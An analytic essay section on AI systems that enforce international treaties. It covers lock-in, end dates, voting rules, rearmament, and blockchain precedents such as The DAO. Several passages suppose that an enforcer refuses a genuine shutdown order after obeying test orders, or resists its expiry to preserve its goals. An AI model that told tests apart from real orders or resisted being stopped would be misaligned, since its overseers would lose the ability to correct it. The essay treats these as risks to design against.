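Someone has to judge the facts of each case before holding a state responsible for past violations, finding a threat to peace or invoking self-defence, and the Security Council has to vote. An AI enforcer that kept disabling Norvia's chips automatically would be applying a treaty that no longer bound Norvia, and its operators could be liable for the damage. *Treaty-Following AI* argues that the law can hold states responsible for AI agents that depend completely on them or act under their effective control, and similar reasoning could apply to a jointly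 run enforcer. It would be safer to program the enforcer to stop acting against Norvia on the day Norvia is released from the treaty, and to report any signs of dangerous training to the remaining governments, which would then have to decide how to respond.

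## Whether AI enforcement can be permanent and how it could be made to expire

If Norvia left the agreement, the AI enforcer would lose its authority over Norvia alone. Ending its authority over every state is harder, because an AI system that held the members' weapons might be able to keep its power for as long as its instructions required.

### How an enforcer could last

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, argues that institutions run by AI could pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The paper assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Its argument is mainly about what would be technically possible. One of its examples is a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction.

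Permanent enforcement would first require preserving the agreement's goals without error. AI systems that had studied the parties' intentions could answer questions the negotiators never considered, which a treaty text can't do, and engineers could store those systems as digital files. Random faults would damage some copies, so the institution would compare several and follow the majority. If each of five copies independently had a 1% chance of a fault in the same place, the majority would be wrong about once in 100,000 cases. Keeping copies in different countries would prevent a single fire or earthquake from destroying them all.

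AI systems must then keep pursuing those goals. Nobody can yet reliably give an AI system the goals its designers intend, but Forethought expects that solving a simpler version of this problem would be enough. A dominant enforcer would not have to be more intelligent than people, and it could misjudge borderline cases as long as it stopped flagrant violations. Its goals might still drift as it learned about a changing world. To prevent this, the institution could frequently reset its systems to a tested state. For a hard decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original system, brief each one differently and compare their verdicts. An institution that feared drift enough could refuse to consider any new ideas.

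Finally, it must be impossible for anyone to displace the institution. If most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and armed it, it could run far more loyal AI systems than there were people. It would have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival institution, and from settling parts of space beyond its control. Forethought's main doubt about this step is that cyberattacks might do worldwide damage if power were highly centralised.

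Forethought considers the first and third steps solid and the second less certain, since no one has ruled out every source of drift. But the third step applies to few of the proposals for AI enforcement, because locked chips wear out and states can replace their own AI agents. Only a jointly built AI with most of the world's weapons would come close to fitting it, and only if both the United States and China took part.

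### An end date as one more instruction

According to the argument, such an institution would continue until something outside stopped it or "until the values in question imply that they should stop". The second condition matters for treaties because it would allow enforcement to expire. If engineers could make an AI system preserve a weapons ban for a million years, they could also make it preserve an instruction to stop enforcing the ban on 1 January 2060, since the same error correction would protect that date.

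Forethought is divided on whether lasting institutions would be desirable. Locking in bad values could be catastrophic, but some stability might be necessary to protect basic rights or to stop someone else from imposing worse values permanently. Forethought suggests that an institution could resist every change except those from a few accepted sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection.

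An end date could still conflict with the enforcer's other goals. The third step assumes an institution that tries to keep its power as long as possible. If engineers told an AI system to prevent war and separately told it to stop in 2060, it might conclude that stopping would cause a war. Engineers would have to make the date part of the goal itself, along with an instruction not to influence whether the members renewed the system's authority.

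Testing this would be difficult. Engineers could simulate the final day many times, but Forethought warns that an AI system might behave well in every test and badly in response to something that it can recognise and testers can't produce. Members would sign a genuine order to stop with cryptographic keys so that nobody could forge it. The enforcer could use those signatures to recognise the genuine order, and refuse it after obeying every mock one.

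Members could reduce the danger by using their real keys regularly, for example to suspend one minor rule for a week each year. They would learn whether the enforcer obeyed genuine orders when little was at stake. They could also examine its internal computations for signs that it was trying to work out whether an order was a test.

### Why rivals might choose permanence

The essay *Freeing Thucydides* (2026) predicts that rivals would not want an end date. It credits Buck Shlegeris with the underlying idea that AI could stop rising and declining powers from fighting. Arms races and wars are expensive, so rivals with a trusted enforcer should prefer a settlement that reflects their relative strength. The essay expects them to give up military power for good rather than leave the balance open to challenge. Small agreements would grow into comprehensive ones, perhaps very quickly.

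Forethought describes how an institution could become long-lasting even if it is not very stable at first. Its founders might make it secure for a few decades, then for a few hundred years, as they gained experience and settled on what they wanted. Much of the work, such as building central enforcement of international agreements, would come at the beginning, and extending the institution's life might then take little more.

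The essay's historical precedents are the American states, which handed military power to a federal government, and the European Union. European history partly supports the prediction. From 1952, the European Coal and Steel Community gave a joint authority power over six countries' coal and steel under a treaty with a 50-year term. When the treaty expired in 2002, the European Community, which had no end date, took over its functions. But the members kept their own armies, and since 2009 a treaty article has allowed any of them to leave the European Union, as Britain did in 2020. The American constitution did not say whether states could leave, and the Civil War settled the question.

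The weakest part of the argument is the inference that if everyone accepts an agreement, everyone will want it to be permanent. Suppose a country has 40% of two rivals' combined military power and expects to have 60% in twenty years. A permanent settlement based on today's shares would deny it that future advantage, so it would want a larger share now or a limited term. Its rival might concede the larger share if it expected the same shift, but not if it thought the shift would never come. In that case, a limited-term agreement could be the only kind both would accept.

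The essay offers a low-confidence guess that sufficiently powerful AI systems could construct these deals. But inspecting a model does not by itself reveal how it will behave, and one side could sabotage a system that both helped to train. Governments might bar their AI systems from bargaining, or one country might gain a decisive lead before anyone builds a trusted enforcer. If the AI systems were loyal to political leaders rather than to their countries, those leaders could divide the world among themselves and take everyone else's property. People excluded from that bargain would badly need it to have an end date but would have no say in its terms.

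One commenter objected that as the stakes rose, the fear of losing could become intolerable and lead to war. The commenter thought the essay should have compared how fast AI improves cooperation with how fast it increases the danger. Without that comparison, the essay is more convincing about what states would do with a trusted enforcer than about whether they would survive long enough to build one. Another commenter welcomed lasting deals because they would weaken the evolutionary pressures that could otherwise shape the future.

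### The case for an end date

The drafters of an AI agreement could be wrong, for instance about which computations are dangerous, and their countries' values could change. Forethought's 2026 paper on early agreements adds that leaders may sign before they fully understand or trust the AI advice they receive.

It also distinguishes two kinds of regret. A state that insures itself against losing an AI race, and then wins, will wish it had kept everything, but the deal may still have been sensible. Another state may realise that it reasoned badly even given what it knew when it signed. An end date releases both states, so it weakens deals meant to bind the winner of a race, because the winner can wait for the deal to expire.

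Forethought suggests a narrower remedy, in which the parties agree to void a deal if a specified future AI model decides that it was poorly conceived. In a treaty between great powers, whoever trained that model would be tempted to influence its verdict. A cap on what early deals can commit would be simpler. Forethought gives the example of limiting individuals to committing 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. States could similarly limit how much of their military power they hand over in a first agreement.

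In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill recommends making new global governance arrangements "explicitly temporary" as one way to avoid forcing civilisation onto a single path too early.

The objection to binding later generations is much older than AI. In September 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth "belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that people may use it while they live but may not control it after they die. He calculated from mortality tables that most of the adults alive at the time of a vote would be dead about 19 years later, and concluded that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years.

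Madison replied that later generations also inherit improvements and may owe something for them. He feared that regular expiry would cause violent struggles over property and preferred to treat people's silence as consent to existing laws. Jefferson had already argued that a power to repeal laws was no substitute for expiry, because factions and corrupt legislatures could block repeal.

An AI enforcer would strengthen the arguments on both sides of this dispute. A living generation can ignore a dead generation's law if enough people agree, but it could not ignore a law enforced by an AI with a monopoly on weapons. Expiry would also be more dangerous than Madison imagined if the expiring authority were the only thing keeping rival states disarmed.

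Limited terms do not rule out permanence either, because the members might give up the next end date. Suppose they met every ten years, with a 5% chance each time of making the enforcer permanent. The chance that they would do so within 200 years is about 64%. To prevent this, the founders could instruct the enforcer to reject any renewal longer than one term, but that instruction would itself have to be permanent.

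### Who could end the enforcer's authority

Madison and Jefferson were partly arguing about a default. An enforcer's authority could lapse unless the members renewed it, or continue until they ended it. If every member votes, the voting threshold can offset the effect of this choice. The table assumes ten members with one vote each.

| Rule | Members who can end the authority together | If nobody votes |
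|---|---|---|
| Lapses unless all ten renew | 1 | Ends |
| Lapses unless seven renew | 4 | Ends |
| Lapses unless four renew | 7 | Ends |
| Continues unless seven vote to end it | 7 | Continues |
| Continues unless all ten vote to end it | 10 | Continues |

The third and fourth rules can give different results only when some of the ten members don't vote, which could happen because of a coup, a war or an attack on communications. If missing votes ended the enforcer's authority, a state that wanted to rearm could try to block the others' votes. A government that controlled the voting system could keep the authority in force if missing votes extended it indefinitely. The members might instead let missing votes extend the authority for one year, and no more than twice in a row.

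Few great powers would like a vote in which every state counts equally. The United States and China would probably each insist on a veto. A veto over renewal would let either country end the agreement. A veto over termination would let either one keep it in force, so a country that expected to fall behind would want that kind. If both countries expected to be ahead by the renewal date, both might accept a veto over renewal.

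Drafters would also have to decide who casts a state's vote. Leaders who benefit from a settlement may renew it against their citizens' wishes, so a treaty could require approval by legislatures or referendums. Over a century or two, states may also merge, or break up as the Soviet Union did. Giving every successor a vote could change which side had a majority, and might even encourage a government to divide its country on paper to gain votes.

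A vote would have little effect if the enforcer could ignore it. One physical safeguard would be to run the enforcer on computers that need licences from the members and stop working if those licences are not renewed. But any mechanism that could stop a faulty enforcer could also stop a working one, perhaps just before an attack. If a shutdown required several members to withhold their licences, sabotage would be harder, but so would stopping a dangerous enforcer.

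### Returning power without a rush to rearm

At the end of its term, an enforcer that held the members' weapons would have to return them, destroy them or pass them to a successor. Suppose it held 100 units of military force for five states and returned them in equal shares. After returning 62.5 units, it would have 37.5 left, as much as any three states combined. Beyond that point, it could no longer be sure of protecting the other two against those three. It could therefore return the first 60 units slowly, checking at each stage that nobody was preparing an attack, and then return the rest quickly.

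Equal shares would rarely satisfy everyone, because a large country would expect more than a small one. Shares based on what each state originally handed in might make no sense fifty years later. The founders could fix a formula in advance, but then every state would know how strong its rivals would become on the final day.

If the enforcer had scrapped the weapons, the danger would be that some states could rebuild them faster than others. Suppose three states needed 6, 12 and 18 months. If the restrictions ended for all of them on the same day, the fastest would be armed six months before the second and a year before the third. The enforcer could instead lift them a year early for the slowest state and six months early for the second, so that all three finished together. It would have to keep preventing attacks until then. Each state would also have a reason to exaggerate how long it needed,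 so inspectors would have to check factories and stocks of materials rather than rely on what governments told them.

States might avoid rearming altogether if the enforcer's power to use force expired but the ban did not. The ban could become an ordinary treaty with inspections, and governments would again decide how to respond to violations. Members would have some warning if a state began to rearm, though a frightened government might still prefer to move first.

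Limits on AI would be easier to phase out than a disarmament agreement, because the enforcer could raise them gradually. If a cap of 10²⁴ operations doubled every three months, it would take about 20 months to reach 10²⁶. Developers would not gain a large advantage on any single day, although those with the best algorithms would gain the most from each increase.

### Code that nobody was supposed to change

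Blockchains, which are shared records kept by many independent computers, provide a small test of rules meant to be irrevocable. Some can run smart contracts, programs that hold and pay out money without a bank. In 2016 investors put about $150 million worth of the cryptocurrency ether into The DAO (short for decentralised autonomous organisation), an investment fund run by a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain. The fund's terms stated that the code took precedence over any description of it in words.

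On 17 June 2016 an attacker used a flaw in the code's exit procedure to take about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million. Investors could split off from the fund with their share of the money, but the program paid them before it updated its record of what they owned, so the attacker could claim the same share repeatedly. The code also made anyone who split off wait several weeks before spending the money, which gave the others time to respond.

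Ethereum's developers wrote new software that moved the ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. Most of the network adopted it on 20 July. A minority objected that this broke the promise of unchangeable code and kept running the old version, now called Ethereum Classic, in which the reversal never happened. Undoing the theft required the agreement of enough of the people who ran the network's computers, and no single investor could have done it alone.

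Rules written into unchangeable software can outlast a powerful government's objection when the people who run the system do not agree to stop them. Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency payments come from, runs on smart contracts whose developers gave up the power to change them in 2020. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on the service in 2022, but the contracts kept running. In November 2024 an American appeals court ruled that the sanctions could not cover the unchangeable contracts, because nobody could own or control them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

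Some later organisations wrote exit rights into their code more carefully. Moloch DAO, launched in 2019 to fund work on Ethereum, let members leave with a proportional share of the common fund. After each vote, members who had not supported the proposal had a week to leave before it took effect. If a treaty allowed a majority to change the enforcer's rules, it could similarly let an outvoted state withdraw before the new rules applied to it.

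Generous exit rights can also attract people who join in order to leave. In September 2023 the holders of more than half the tokens in Nouns DAO, an online art and funding collective, split off with about $27 million. Some had bought tokens for less than each token's share of the fund, so they profited by leaving. A state might likewise join an agreement to gain a claim on shared chips or weapons and then withdraw with them.

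The comparison with states fails in three ways. A member that withdraws its share of a fund leaves the other members' shares intact, but a state that withdraws its share of an arsenal can attack the others. Ethereum could split into two versions so that each side kept the one it preferred, but states share one world, where an enforcer either holds their weapons or does not. The operators who reversed the theft only had to install different software, which the old program could not prevent, whereas states that had given up their weapons would need the enforcer's cooperation to get them back.
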